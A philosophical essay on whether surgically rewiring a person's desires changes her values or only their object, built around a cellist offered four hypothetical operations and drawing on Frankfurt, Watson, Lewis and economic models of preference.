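# Changing what a person wants: when rewiring changes values and when it changes only the object of desire

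## The rewiring question and the distinctions it needs

Rewiring is a direct alteration of the brain that changes what someone wants, likes or approves of without giving her reasons. Drugs, disease and implanted electrodes sometimes have similar effects, but philosophers mostly discuss rewiring through imagined cases in which a surgeon can change one thing and leave the rest of a person alone. Some of these changes would only give an old concern a new target, as when a man who lives for football wakes up supporting a different club. Others would replace the concern, as when he wakes up with no interest in sport and a passion for stamps. Where the line falls between the two depends on what it is to value something, on which philosophers have no agreed account. The same disagreement affects the questions of whether a person has good grounds for refusing the change, whether it could be good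 for her, and whether she would still be the same person afterwards.

### Ines and the four operations

Ines is a cellist who has played since she was seven. She has a quartet and a dozen pupils, and she thinks making music is one of the few things worth devoting a life to. A surgeon offers her four operations. He will not argue with her or show her any evidence. Each operation would change something about her while she sleeps but leave her memory, intelligence and musical skill intact.

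She plays the cello for its dark tone, close to the human voice, and for the company of other players. The viola operation gives her the firm belief that the viola would provide more of both, so she goes looking for a viola.

The clarinet operation changes her taste, so the cello now sounds dull to her and the clarinet sounds lovely. She still thinks making music is well worth doing, and she means to continue on the clarinet.

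The slot-machine operation gives her an urge to play a slot-machine game on her phone. She gets no pleasure from the game and sees no reason to play it. She loves the cello as much as ever, but she keeps reaching for the phone.

The bottle-cap operation makes her want to collect bottle caps instead of making music. She enjoys collecting them, approves of a life spent that way, and wants to stay as she is now.

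The viola operation changes what Ines wants without acting directly on any desire. She can also find out that it misled her. If she borrows a viola for a month and the tone disappoints her, she will go back to the cello. The clarinet operation is different because no trial could show her that the clarinet does not really sound lovely to her.

People who worry about changes in their own values often sort them along similar lines. In some informal notes, Brewer distinguishes three kinds of change: corrections of belief, which many supposed differences in values turn out to be; shallow changes, such as coming to like jazz; and deep changes, in which something basic alters. She adds a case in which a person cares about a category of thing and then learns that she was confused about what belongs to it, as Ines might if she came to see that improvising counts as making music. The viola operation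 looks like a correction of belief, and the clarinet operation looks like a shallow change. The slot-machine urge has no obvious place in the list. Calling a change "deep" also labels the difficulty more than it resolves it, because the disagreement is about what makes one change deeper than another.

### Wanting, liking and valuing

Most desires have several parts. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant, dislikes being without it, keeps thinking about it and judges that tea would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ largely over which part is essential. On the most widely held theory, it is the tendency to act. On rival theories, it is pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention, a kind of learning, or the whole combination. Ines's surgeon can separate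 these parts, so each of the main ones needs its own term.

Wanting is being drawn to something, and a person's effort to get it is the evidence that she wants it. The effort can be absent for a while. Someone may crave a mango and not be willing to go to the shops, and Ines wants to play the Schubert quintet even while she is asleep. At such times she still has a tendency to do whatever she believes is likely to get her the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the definition has to mention belief. A woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter, but nobody would conclude that she wants to. If the surgeon had only made Ines's thumb twitch towards the screen, he would have given her a tic. But she hunts for the phone when her daughter hides it and goes out to buy a charger when the battery dies, so he has given her a desire.

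Liking something is taking pleasure in it when one has it. People usually like what they want, so "wanting" and "liking" can seem nearly synonymous, but cases like the slot-machine game show the difference. Such cases may also occur outside thought experiments. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, restate their theory that drugs can make some people want a drug more without making them like it more. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write of addicts who see nothing good in their drug and still want it intensely. They also point out that an addictive desire is not typically one of the considerations a person weighs when deliberating. Ines's urge works the same way. If a friend asked what she had to balance in planning her evening, she would mention the rehearsal and her daughter's homework, and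 the game would not occur to her as a reason for anything.

Valuing is a stronger attitude than wanting or liking, and its nature is in dispute. It can outlast wanting, or at least seem to. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe Barak, a devoted partner who becomes seriously depressed. He stops working at the relationship, his partner Abby's good and bad news hardly moves him, and he no longer gives her needs special weight when he makes decisions. Yet he sincerely says that he values the partnership. Jahn and Beck find it equally understandable to agree with him and to think he has stopped valuing it. If Ines became depressed like Barak and didn't play the cello all winter, her friends would probably disagree about whether she still valued playing.

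The noun "values" can also mean the things that are worth valuing, regardless of who values them. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, connects the two senses by proposing that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. People can therefore value things that are not values, because few of us are in ideal conditions. The question of whether an operation changes Ines's values is about her attitudes. She could value bottle caps even if they were unworthy of anybody's devotion.

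### Ends, means and objects

An ultimate preference is a preference for something for its own sake, not as a means to or a source of something else. Much of what Ines wants in an ordinary week is not ultimate. She wants rosin so the bow will grip the string, and she wants the car back from the garage so she can get to rehearsal. Many wants are mixed, held partly for their object's own sake and partly for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who desires his child's welfare for the child's own sake and also because he would sleep badly if the child were doing poorly. Similarly, Ines teaches for the fees and because she wants her pupils to play well.

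Ines's desire to play the cello is harder to classify. Playing the cello is already making music, whereas rosin is only a means to it. Philosophers call this kind of desire a realizer desire, which aims at one instance of something the person wants for its own sake. If this is the only reason Ines wants to play the cello, the clarinet would do as well once it had come to sound lovely to her. But she may also love the cello for itself, as people love a particular house, and then the clarinet operation would end an attachment that the clarinet can't replace. We can't tell from the description of the case which is true of her.

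A related distinction is between the object of a desire and a trait. The object is the particular thing, activity or person desired. A trait is a lasting disposition of a person, such as kindness or a love of music. The cello is an object of Ines's desire, while her love of music is a trait that could remain even if another object replaced the cello.

But the object of a desire is less definite than it looks. "Nora desires tea" doesn't specify whether she wants to have a cup or to drink one, or whether she wants it now or some day. When we say that Ines wants the cello, we might mean that she wants to play that instrument, to make that kind of sound, or to make music. The clarinet operation changes the object under the first two descriptions but not the third. The description can also be wider still. If Ines has always wanted an absorbing pursuit that rewards patience, then even the bottle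 caps are only a new target for an old concern. Anyone who distinguishes changing a value from changing its object has to say which description counts and why.

### Desires about desires

Ines's desire to play is a first-order desire, a desire for some ordinary thing in the world. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to smoke less. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt brought the idea to prominence in 1971 and illustrated it with drug addicts, one of whom hates his addiction. As Rostbøll explains in a discussion of Frankfurt's theory, this addict does desire the drug, since otherwise he would not be an addict, but he does not want to desire it. Ines is in the same position after the slot-machine operation.

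Another of Frankfurt's addicts is content with his condition. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever it took to regain his desire for the drug if he felt inclined to abstain. The bottle-cap operation leaves Ines in much the same state. If her passion for caps began to fade, she would ask the surgeon to restore it.

A second-order desire can be shallow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such desires are typically just means to something else, and gives the example of wanting to be rid of an urge to shout at a drunk in the street only because he might throw a rock through your window. Ines, too, might object to the slot-machine urge simply because it eats into her practice time. Second-order desires can also change along with the desires they endorse. Before the bottle-cap operation, Ines wants to go on wanting to make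 music, and afterwards she wants to go on wanting caps. It is not obvious why her earlier approval should carry more authority than her later one.

A conditional desire, in the sense that matters for rewiring, is a desire for something only on condition that one goes on wanting it. Ines wants grilled sardines on Friday, provided she still fancies them then. If she doesn't, she loses nothing by going without. Her wish that her pupils play well does not seem conditional in this way. She wants them to play well next year whether or not she still cares about it then, and the thought that she might stop caring would trouble her now.

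### Three questions

The first question is which of the four operations change Ines's values, and the answer depends on which of three views of valuing is right. On the first view, a person's values are her ultimate preferences. On the second, they are what she endorses. Jahn and Beck quote two versions of this view. Lewis took valuing to be desiring to desire, while Gary Watson tied it to judging something good. On the third view, to value a thing is to care about it, which for Samuel Scheffler involves believing it worthwhile, being emotionally vulnerable where it is concerned, and treating it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do.

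It is also unclear what it would show if she refused. Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) asks readers whether they would snap their fingers and wake up with entirely different tastes in food, books, colours and jokes, and guesses that nearly everyone would say no. The obvious explanation is that the switch would be a nuisance, so the post supposes that your friends' tastes change too and that you wake up knowing where to find the things you now like. It also supposes that you will be pleased with your new preferences. It guesses that people would still say no, and the only explanation left is something like "because that's me", which might be a reason that needs no further support or a deep bias.

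The most likely bias seems to be what psychologists call status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are because they are that way, not because they are better. If Ines turns down the bottle caps, it may be because she values her love of music, or only because she is used to it. Whether she would be making a mistake is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the change would be good for her.

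The remaining question is whether the woman who wakes up is Ines. Numerical identity is being one and the same individual over time, however much that individual has changed. A cello is still the same cello after it loses its varnish and gets a new bridge, but a second cello that matches it in every detail is a different one. When Ines's husband complains after the bottle-cap operation that she is not the woman he married, he probably means that her character has changed, as he might after a religious conversion. If he means it literally, the woman he married no longer exists, and somebody else has her face and her memories. In that case the operation did not give Ines new values, because she did not survive it.

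## Values as ultimate preferences

On the simplest of the three views, a person's values are her ultimate preferences, the things she wants for their own sake. To tell whether an operation has changed Ines's values, we have to ask what she wanted the cello for. If her ultimate preferences are the same and only her beliefs, abilities or circumstances have changed, she has kept her values.

### The case for the view

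Nobody thinks Ines changes her values when she changes her brand of rosin. Larger changes often turn out to be changes of means too. Suppose one of her pupils gives up the cello at fifteen and takes up rowing. If he only ever played for the company, and his friends have left the youth orchestra for the boat club, he still wants the same thing, even though he seems to have stopped caring about music.

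People also misjudge what they like. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, in *Preference Discovery*, model people who must learn their tastes by trying things. These people can keep misranking goods even after their choices seem to have settled, because their choices affect which goods they learn about. A woman who discovers opera at fifty may have had a taste for it all along.

Another argument concerns method. "Her tastes changed" fits any behaviour, so it explains very little. If we assume that her ends are fixed, we have to look for something else that changed, and often we find it. Stigler and Becker take this argument furthest in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They call appeals to changed or differing tastes a convenient crutch and propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They accept that nobody could prove this directly and rest their case on how well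 the assumption predicts behaviour.

Someone who holds that values are ultimate preferences can accept that these preferences differ from person to person and that a surgeon could presumably alter them. They can still use Stigler and Becker's method to show how much of a person's behaviour can change while her ultimate preferences stay the same.

### How a fixed utility function can produce new choices

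A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers. In older consumer theory, the function covers the goods and services that people buy. Stigler and Becker apply it instead to more basic goods that people produce for themselves, such as music appreciation. Nobody can buy music appreciation ready-made, so people produce it from purchases, such as concert tickets, and their own time and skill. It has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit.

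Skill accounts for much of the change in what people choose. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that people who hear a lot of good music tend to develop a stronger taste for it. Stigler and Becker think the taste stays the same. Listening builds skill, and skill makes each later hour yield more appreciation, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and people consume more of it. An hour spent on music today also saves time in the future, and they subtract that saving from the cost of the hour. Someone with few years left has less to gain from new skills, which is how they explain why old people adapt less than the young to a lasting change in their surroundings, even when both want the same things.

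Ines's move to the clarinet can be a change of this kind. Suppose she has 30 free hours a week and her utility is M × Z, where M is how much she gets out of music, in arbitrary units, and Z is the hours she has left for everything else. Before the operation, an hour on the cello gives her 4 units of music and an hour on the clarinet gives her 1. A unit therefore takes her 15 minutes on the cello and an hour on the clarinet, so she plays only the cello. Her utility is highest when she plays for 15 hours a week, which gives her 60 × 15 = 900. An hour more or less would give her 896.

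The clarinet operation makes the cello sound dull, so Ines now gets only 1 unit from an hour of playing it. The clarinet sounds lovely, but she is a beginner and gets 2 units an hour from it. After two years of practice she gets 5.

| | Units per hour on the cello | Units per hour on the clarinet | Lowest cost of a unit | What she plays | Utility (M × Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 4 | 1 | 15 minutes | Cello, 15 hours | 60 × 15 = 900 |
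| Just after it | 1 | 2 | 30 minutes | Clarinet, 15 hours | 30 × 15 = 450 |
| Two years later | 1 | 5 | 12 minutes | Clarinet, 15 hours | 75 × 15 = 1,125 |

The formula M × Z stays the same throughout. Ines changes instruments because she can now make more music per hour on the clarinet than on the cello. (The example leaves out the future time that practice saves, which would give her a reason to play more at the start.) In Stigler and Becker's terms, the surgeon has changed what an hour at the cello produces but not what she wants from it, though in everyday speech we would say he has changed her taste in instruments.

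Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. They argue that an advertisement makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of some basic good they already want, whereas other economists had argued that advertisers create new desires. To the buyer, this belief is like a fall in the price of the basic good. The viola operation has the same effect as an extremely persuasive advertisement for violas.

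### What motivates her and how she weighs it

The formula M × Z treats music as a single good, but Ines wants at least two things from playing, the dark tone and the company, and she may not always have both in mind. *Where do preferences come from* (Dietrich and List, 2010) offers a model of preference change that allows for this. It treats each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate the person at any given time. Her "weighing relation" ranks bundles of properties. She prefers one option to another when its motivating properties rank higher, and she is indifferent between two options whose motivating properties are the same.

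Suppose Ines has three ways to spend the evening. Playing the cello alone gives her the dark tone, playing the clarinet in a wind band gives her company, and playing the cello in her quartet gives her both. She ranks having both highest, then tone alone, then company alone, then neither. The table shows what happens to her preferences if company becomes her only motivation, and if both still motivate her but company comes to outweigh tone.

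| What motivates her | Which she ranks higher | Her preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and company | Tone | Quartet, cello alone, band |
| Company only | Tone | Quartet and band equally, then cello alone |
| Tone and company | Company | Quartet, band, cello alone |

Either change makes her prefer the band to playing alone, so a friend who offered her only those two options couldn't tell which change had happened. The friend could find out by also offering the quartet, which has both company and tone. If only company motivates her, she has no preference between the quartet and the band. If she now ranks company above tone, she still prefers the quartet. Reminding her of the tone would also help, because a good recording might lead her to play alone again if tone had merely stopped motivating her.

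In Dietrich and List's model, a person's weighing relation stays stable while what motivates her varies with the context, so it is natural to identify her values with the weighing and to count a change in it as a change of values. They describe a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would find the wine's tempting properties salient and want to drink. Entering the bar would change what motivates him, but it would be odd to say that it changed his values.

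But one of their own examples makes it hard to identify values with the weighing alone. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets 3. Every player ranks outcomes by adding up the payoffs that motivate him. A player motivated only by his own payoff refuses to cooperate, because refusing always gets him 1 more. A player motivated by both payoffs always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if he doesn't. The selfish player and the generous one have the same weighing relation. Yet if surgery permanently stopped the generous player from being motivated by what happens to other people, most of us would say that it had changed his values.

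Some changes in motivation should probably count as changes of value too. Dietrich and List's model includes the set of motivational states that are psychologically possible for a person, so we can distinguish a property that happens not to motivate Ines this evening from one that can no longer motivate her at all. When a property can no longer motivate her, her values have changed, even if she would still rank it as before. This distinction also helps explain why people disagree about Barak, the depressed partner who sincerely says he values a relationship that no longer moves him. It is unclear whether Abby's needs can no longer motivate him or just don't motivate him for now.

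### How broadly to describe an end

We have assumed that Ines's end is to make music, or to have a dark tone and good company. But we can describe an end broadly or narrowly, as we can the object of a desire, and the view's verdicts depend on the description. Economists have met a version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a customer may prefer coffee to tea for drinking, while a merchant may prefer it for stocking. Economists responded by describing people's preferences in terms of what they produce with the goods they buy, as Stigler and Becker do. But we still have to decide how to describe what they produce.

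If Ines's end is enjoyment, the cello, the clarinet and the bottle caps are all ways of achieving it. The slot-machine game gives her no enjoyment, but we can include it by saying her end is satisfaction, meaning getting whatever she wants. None of the four operations changes her values on that description. If her end is to play the cello, all four do. Even the viola operation counts, because she puts the cello away, and the slot-machine operation gives her an end she didn't have before. Stigler and Becker also sometimes describe ends very broadly. They suggest that jewellery contributes to a person's social prestige and so competes with large cars, elaborate parties and a respected occupation.

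We can even define her utility function so that no operation can change it. We include the state of her brain among the things the function covers, so that it assigns one number to an hour of cello with her present brain and another to an hour of cello with the altered one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a similar move while asking which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. They use "cognitive state" to mean everything that affects how someone evaluates outcomes, including her beliefs and emotions. They argue that adding this state to the description of the situation doesn't settle which of her evaluations should count, a question that also arises for anyone choosing on behalf of a future self. Adding it also doesn't settle whether her values have changed, because the function stays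 the same whether they have or not.

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, asks how much of people's behaviour we can explain by assuming that their tastes are fixed and universal. He compares three models. In classical conditioning, a person's preferences change only because she gets new information. Jeffrey conditioning also allows for changes in her prior beliefs, and generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change as well.

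The viola operation doesn't fit classical conditioning very well, because the surgeon gives Ines no information, but we can represent it as a change in her beliefs. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) uses Richard Jeffrey's formula, in which the desirability of an option is the average value of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a viola with the tone Ines wants is worth 10 to her and one without it is worth 2, and she thinks a viola has a 20% chance of having the tone. The viola is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is less than the 7 she gives the cello. The operation raises the probability to 90%, which makes the viola worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. She still gives the same values to a viola with the tone and a viola without it.

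In the 2009 published version of the article, Bradley objects that keeping tastes fixed may require assumptions about people's beliefs that are as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. Dietrich and List add that information is the wrong kind of explanation for some changes. People generally don't unlearn what they have learned, so it is hard to see how information could make someone switch back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change. We could avoid the difficulty by describing her options in much finer detail, but we would then have to suppose that she has beliefs and preferences about all that detail.

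Even if fundamental desires can change, we still need a good description of them. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) criticises Bradley's model for being unrealistic and leaving out an important mechanism of change. He also explains that the model is about how a person's preferences can stay consistent when some of them change. We can use such a model to work out how the rest of Ines's preferences should adjust after an operation, but not whether the preferences that changed were among her values.

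The best reply to the problem is that a description is justified only if it predicts further choices. Stigler and Becker hold their own thesis to this standard, and it can be applied to Ines. Suppose a broken wrist kept her from the cello for three months last year. There was a choir and a chess club nearby, and she would have found either absorbing. She joined the choir, and would have done so even if chess had been much cheaper. We would expect this if her end is to make music. If she only wanted an absorbing pursuit, she should have been willing to take the cheaper one. Wanting only to play the cello wouldn't explain her choice either, because the choir would then have had nothing more to offer her than the chess club did.

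The formula M × Z also makes a risky prediction, that Ines will give half of her free time to music however much she gets from an hour of playing. If she gave the clarinet only five hours a week, we couldn't rescue the formula by adjusting the figures for the two instruments. We would have to conclude that the formula was wrong all along or that the surgeon had changed how much she cares about music. Dietrich and List's model is testable in the same way. If only tone and company can motivate Ines, and each instrument either has or lacks each of them, there are at most four different bundles, so she can't rank five instruments in strict order of preference.

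"Enjoyment" does badly by this standard. We can use it to predict that Ines will choose the choir over the chess club only if we add that she enjoys singing more than chess. After the bottle-cap operation, we have to say instead that she enjoys bottle caps more than either. All our predictions come from the list of things she enjoys, and the operation has changed that list. A defender of "enjoyment" might point out that the clarinet operation also changes a list, since it alters how much music Ines gets from each instrument. But "making music" still lets us predict something we couldn't predict from the list alone, that when the cello goes dull she will look for another instrument and not for a chess set.

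This reply doesn't always identify a single description. Ines might want to make music, or she might want to make beautiful sounds of any kind. Both descriptions predict the same choices until somebody offers her a job recording birdsong. If nobody ever does, we can't tell from her actual choices which description is right, although we could still ask what she would have chosen. But the reply does rule out the most troublesome descriptions, those on which every operation changes her values or none does, because they predict her choices badly.

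### The verdict on the four operations

The viola operation changes Ines's beliefs and leaves her values alone.

The clarinet operation doesn't change her values either, if she played the cello only to make music. If she also loved the cello for itself, the operation removes one of her ultimate preferences and leaves her love of music in place. Her joining the choir doesn't show which is true, but we could have asked her beforehand whether she would trade the cello for an instrument with the same tone and as much company. If she would have refused for some reason other than the trouble of switching, she was attached to the cello itself.

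The bottle-cap operation does change her values. She no longer gives any time to music, though her skill is intact and she would maximize M × Z by playing for 15 hours a week. The formula would still fail if an hour of playing now gave her no music, because M, and therefore her utility, would be zero whatever she did with her time, and this would not explain why she wants bottle caps. It is simpler to say that she has lost one ultimate preference and gained another. In Dietrich and List's terms, either she weighs the properties of music differently or they can no longer motivate her, and both are changes of value.

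The slot-machine operation is the hardest for the view to explain. Stigler and Becker's account of addiction does not fit it. They suppose that people use heroin to produce euphoria, and that each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. People unwilling to cut back much on euphoria then take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria. These users still get some of what they want, whereas Ines has never had any pleasure from the game.

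Perhaps Ines plays to quiet a nagging discomfort. The game is then a means to an end she already had, and her values are the same. We could test this by offering her a pill that removes the discomfort for the evening. If she takes it and leaves the phone alone, she was playing for relief, but if she still reaches for the phone, she wants to play the game for its own sake, which is a new ultimate preference. She would rather not have the urge, but on this view that is just one more preference, with no special authority over the others. So if she keeps playing after taking the pill, the view implies that she has come to value a game in which she sees nothing good.

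## Values as what a person endorses or cares about

Ines would be glad if the surgeon removed her urge to play slot machines and horrified if he removed her love of music. If her values are just her ultimate preferences, we can't learn what she values from this difference. The difference matters much more if her values are what she cares about, or what she endorses, either by wanting to want it or by judging it good.

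### Wanting to want something

People have many desires that never move them to act. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) reserves the word "will" for a desire that does move someone to act, or that would if she acted. When a person wants a particular desire to be her will, she has what he calls a second-order volition. He calls a creature without any second-order volitions a "wanton". He thinks animals and very young children are wantons, and that some adults may be too.

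He illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He also has a desire to refrain from taking the drug, and he wants that desire to win. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain and withdraws from his desire for the drug, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict doesn't side with either desire, so he can't lose the conflict between them.

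The addict who is delighted with his addiction also has a second-order volition. His craving would make him take the drug even if he didn't want it to, so Frankfurt doesn't regard his will as free. But the craving also moves him because he wants it to. Frankfurt concludes that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt is writing about freedom and what makes someone a person, and he does not offer a theory of valuing. He allows that people may form second-order volitions without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Lewis's theory of valuing is that to value something is to desire to desire it. Valuing is then a kind of desire, so it is inherently connected to motivation, and the theory needs only the psychology we already believe in.

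Lewis's account can explain why people sometimes seem to value things they have stopped wanting. Suppose that after the clarinet operation Ines hears an old recording of her quartet and wishes she still wanted to play the cello. On Lewis's account, she still values playing it because she wants to want to.

Another of Frankfurt's examples is awkward for Lewis. A physician who treats drug addicts wants to have their craving himself, because he thinks knowing what it is like would help him treat them better. He has no wish to take the drug, and he might even make sure he couldn't get any if the craving came. He desires to desire the drug, but nobody would say he values the drug. Frankfurt can set the case aside because the physician doesn't want the craving to move him to act, and so has no second-order volition. Lewis could set it aside by counting only desires that a person wants to have for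 their own sake, since the physician wants the craving as a means to treating his patients.

This restriction may exclude nearly everything. If we asked Ines why she wants to keep wanting to play, she would probably say that playing is worth it and that she would stop if she lost the desire. She wants the desire for the sake of the music, which suggests that she valued the music before she had any view about her desire for it.

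### Whether a second-order desire has special authority

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Ines wants to play the slot-machine game, and she also wants to be rid of that want. The second desire's higher order doesn't explain why it represents what she values, because she might be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them wins. Adding second-order desires only increases the number of desires in conflict. Third-order desires would raise the same difficulty.

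Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He accepts that there is no theoretical limit to the number of orders of desire, and that only common sense and fatigue stop a person from forming ever higher ones. But he thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, and someone asks whether he wants to want that, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replies that if a decisive commitment only means refusing to go any higher, it is still arbitrary. If it means something more, he argues, then the commitment, rather than the higher-order desire, explains what a person endorses, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without forming any desire about their desires.

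Watson seems right about how people usually decide. When Ines was choosing a career, she presumably asked whether music was worth doing, not which of her desires she wanted to prevail. Watson points out that by asking this kind of question, people often come to value things they had not wanted before. Second-order desires then follow, because Ines's reasons for playing are also reasons to want her desire to play to prevail over her desire to stay in bed.

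In later work, Frankfurt focused more on commitments that a person cannot bring herself to abandon, which he called volitional necessities. Suppose Ines decides to drop her weakest pupil to make room for one who pays better, but when she rings the boy's mother, she finds that she can't do it. She can't resist the slot-machine urge either, but she wishes she could, whereas she doesn't want to be someone who could drop the boy. A commitment of this kind ends the regress to ever higher orders of desire without an arbitrary decision to stop, because she has nothing left to decide. Such a commitment need not be good. A woman may be equally unable to give up a feud with her sister, and a theory of valuing has to allow for this because people do value feuds.

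### Judging something to be good

Watson takes his view from Plato and contrasts it with Hume's. For Hume, people use reason to find out how to get what they want, but not to settle what to want. In decision theory terms, Ines can use reason to work out how likely each outcome is and which action has the highest expected value, but she has to take the values of the outcomes as given. For Plato, judging what is good is also a use of reason, and to judge a thing good is to desire it. "What Ines most wants" can therefore mean either what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest, and these may differ.

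Sometimes what a person wants differs from what she values because she wants something more strongly than she thinks it deserves. In rarer cases she sees no value at all in what she wants. Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in the injury, not even something good that other considerations outweigh. Watson thinks more lasting desires can be like this too. He compares a man who regards his sexual desires as the work of the devil with a man who chooses celibacy because he thinks it will be the most fulfilling life for him. Only the second man thinks he is giving up something of value.

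We can ask Ines the same thing about the slot-machine game. If she never played again, the only drawback she could name would be the discomfort of holding back. Watson grants that discomfort gives a person a reason, but only to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower would do that as well as satisfying it. So on his view Ines doesn't value the game, whether or not a pill for the discomfort would stop her playing, because she sees nothing good in it.

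Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that few people have worked out anything so complete. He requires calm because some desires colour a person's judgement while they last. If Ines thinks, phone in hand, that another game would be well worth it, but thought otherwise an hour ago and will think otherwise in an hour, we shouldn't count the game among her values. Guilt can mislead in a similar way. A woman who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may shrink from it long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. Watson treats her aversion as a desire she doesn't endorse.

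Although Watson separates valuing from desiring, he thinks much of what we value depends on our appetites. People value meals partly because they get hungry and enjoy food, and they would feel a loss if tasteless capsules nourished them and they never felt hungry again. Ines's attachment to the cello may depend on her ear in the same way. If she judges it good to play an instrument that sounds lovely to her, the clarinet operation changes which instrument that is but not her judgement.

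Michael Smith, in a paper from the same symposium as Lewis's, also argues that value judgements are beliefs. In later work he argued that to judge something desirable is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. Ines could therefore be wrong about whether music is worth doing, but simply wanting to play couldn't make her wrong in that way.

If value judgements are beliefs, we need to explain why they motivate people. Smith answers that people judge their options in order to choose between them. If someone could coherently judge an option desirable and still ask "so what?", no further judgement would bring her closer to acting. So a person who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is to that extent irrational. By contrast, someone can know that etiquette requires her to answer a third-person letter in the third person and not care. Smith calls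 this recognising a norm without embracing it. If the surgeon had only taught Ines which bottle caps collectors admire, Ines would have recognised a standard without coming to value anything.

Smith allows that depression can stop people from pursuing what they value. He draws on Michael Stocker's observation that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see all the good they could achieve and lack the will to pursue it. Barak, whose depression leaves him unmoved by his partner's needs, could be one of these people. If he still believes the relationship is good, then on this view he still values it, and his lack of motivation is a lapse of rationality. But Watson holds that if an alleged value never inclined a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, we would have evidence that she didn't hold it.

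*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the objection that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. If a person's considered judgements are to take precedence over her desires, she needs some reason to think that she can evaluate herself correctly, and Watson doesn't supply one. The objection matters more for deciding which of her attitudes she ought to follow than for identifying what she values, since people can value things on poor grounds.

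### When the surgeon installs the endorsement

A surgeon who can install an urge can presumably install approval of it too. Suppose that after the slot-machine operation he also gives Ines a desire to want to play. She still gets no pleasure from the game and sees nothing good in it, but she now values it on Lewis's account. If he then gives her the belief that the game is well worth playing, she seems to value it on Watson's account as well.

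This would be a serious objection to the claim that endorsement makes a value authentically hers. It has less force against the claim that endorsement makes something one of her values, because the obvious reply is that the surgeon has changed her values. Frankfurt accepts such consequences. He imagines that somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and suggests that the addict and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. He sees nothing incoherent in someone else being responsible for a person's having the will she wants. After all, nobody chooses the upbringing that first taught her what to approve of. Whether an attitude's history affects its authority is a separate question.

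Installing endorsement may also be harder than it sounds. According to Watson, people can disown some of their ends only from the standpoint of others they keep. When Ines wakes up believing that the slot-machine game is worth playing, she still has all her other beliefs about what makes a life good. She values skill and company, but the game takes no skill and she plays it alone. If her daughter asks what is good about it, she has no answer, and she may well drop the belief by the end of the week. A single installed second-order desire would be just as vulnerable, because it would conflict with her existing wish to be free of the urge. Frankfurt thinks that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires can leave a person with no second-order volition.

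To make the endorsement last, the surgeon would have to change many of the attitudes the patient could use to criticise it. He must have done something like this in the bottle-cap operation, since Ines approves of a whole life of collecting and wants to stay as she is. She can judge some of her values only by relying on others, so a thorough enough operation leaves her with no grounds for complaint.

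### Appealing to ideal conditions

Lewis uses what people would value under ideal conditions to define what has value, not what people actually value, so his theory doesn't give us a way to discount installed endorsement when we ask what a person values. The surgeon can change what Ines values without making bottle caps valuable. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though he admits that it comes uncomfortably close.

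Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, discusses a version of the theory on which conditions are right when a person is as clear as she feasibly can be about what the thing is like. These conditions would expose the viola operation, because Ines would learn that violas don't have the tone she expected. They wouldn't expose the bottle cap operation, because she already knows what bottle caps are like and the surgeon didn't give her any false belief about them.

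Different ways of reflecting may lead to different conclusions, even for someone who has had no surgery, and even if we require more than clarity, such as a vivid imagination, a calm temper and plenty of time. Suppose Ines is eighteen and plans to try both music and medicine before choosing between them. If she spends a year in a hospital and then a year on tour, she settles on medicine, because the tour seems trivial after what she has seen. If she tours first, she settles on music, because by the time she works in the hospital she has a quartet she can't bear to leave. She has had both kinds of experience either way, and we can't determine from the facts about music and medicine which order was ideal.

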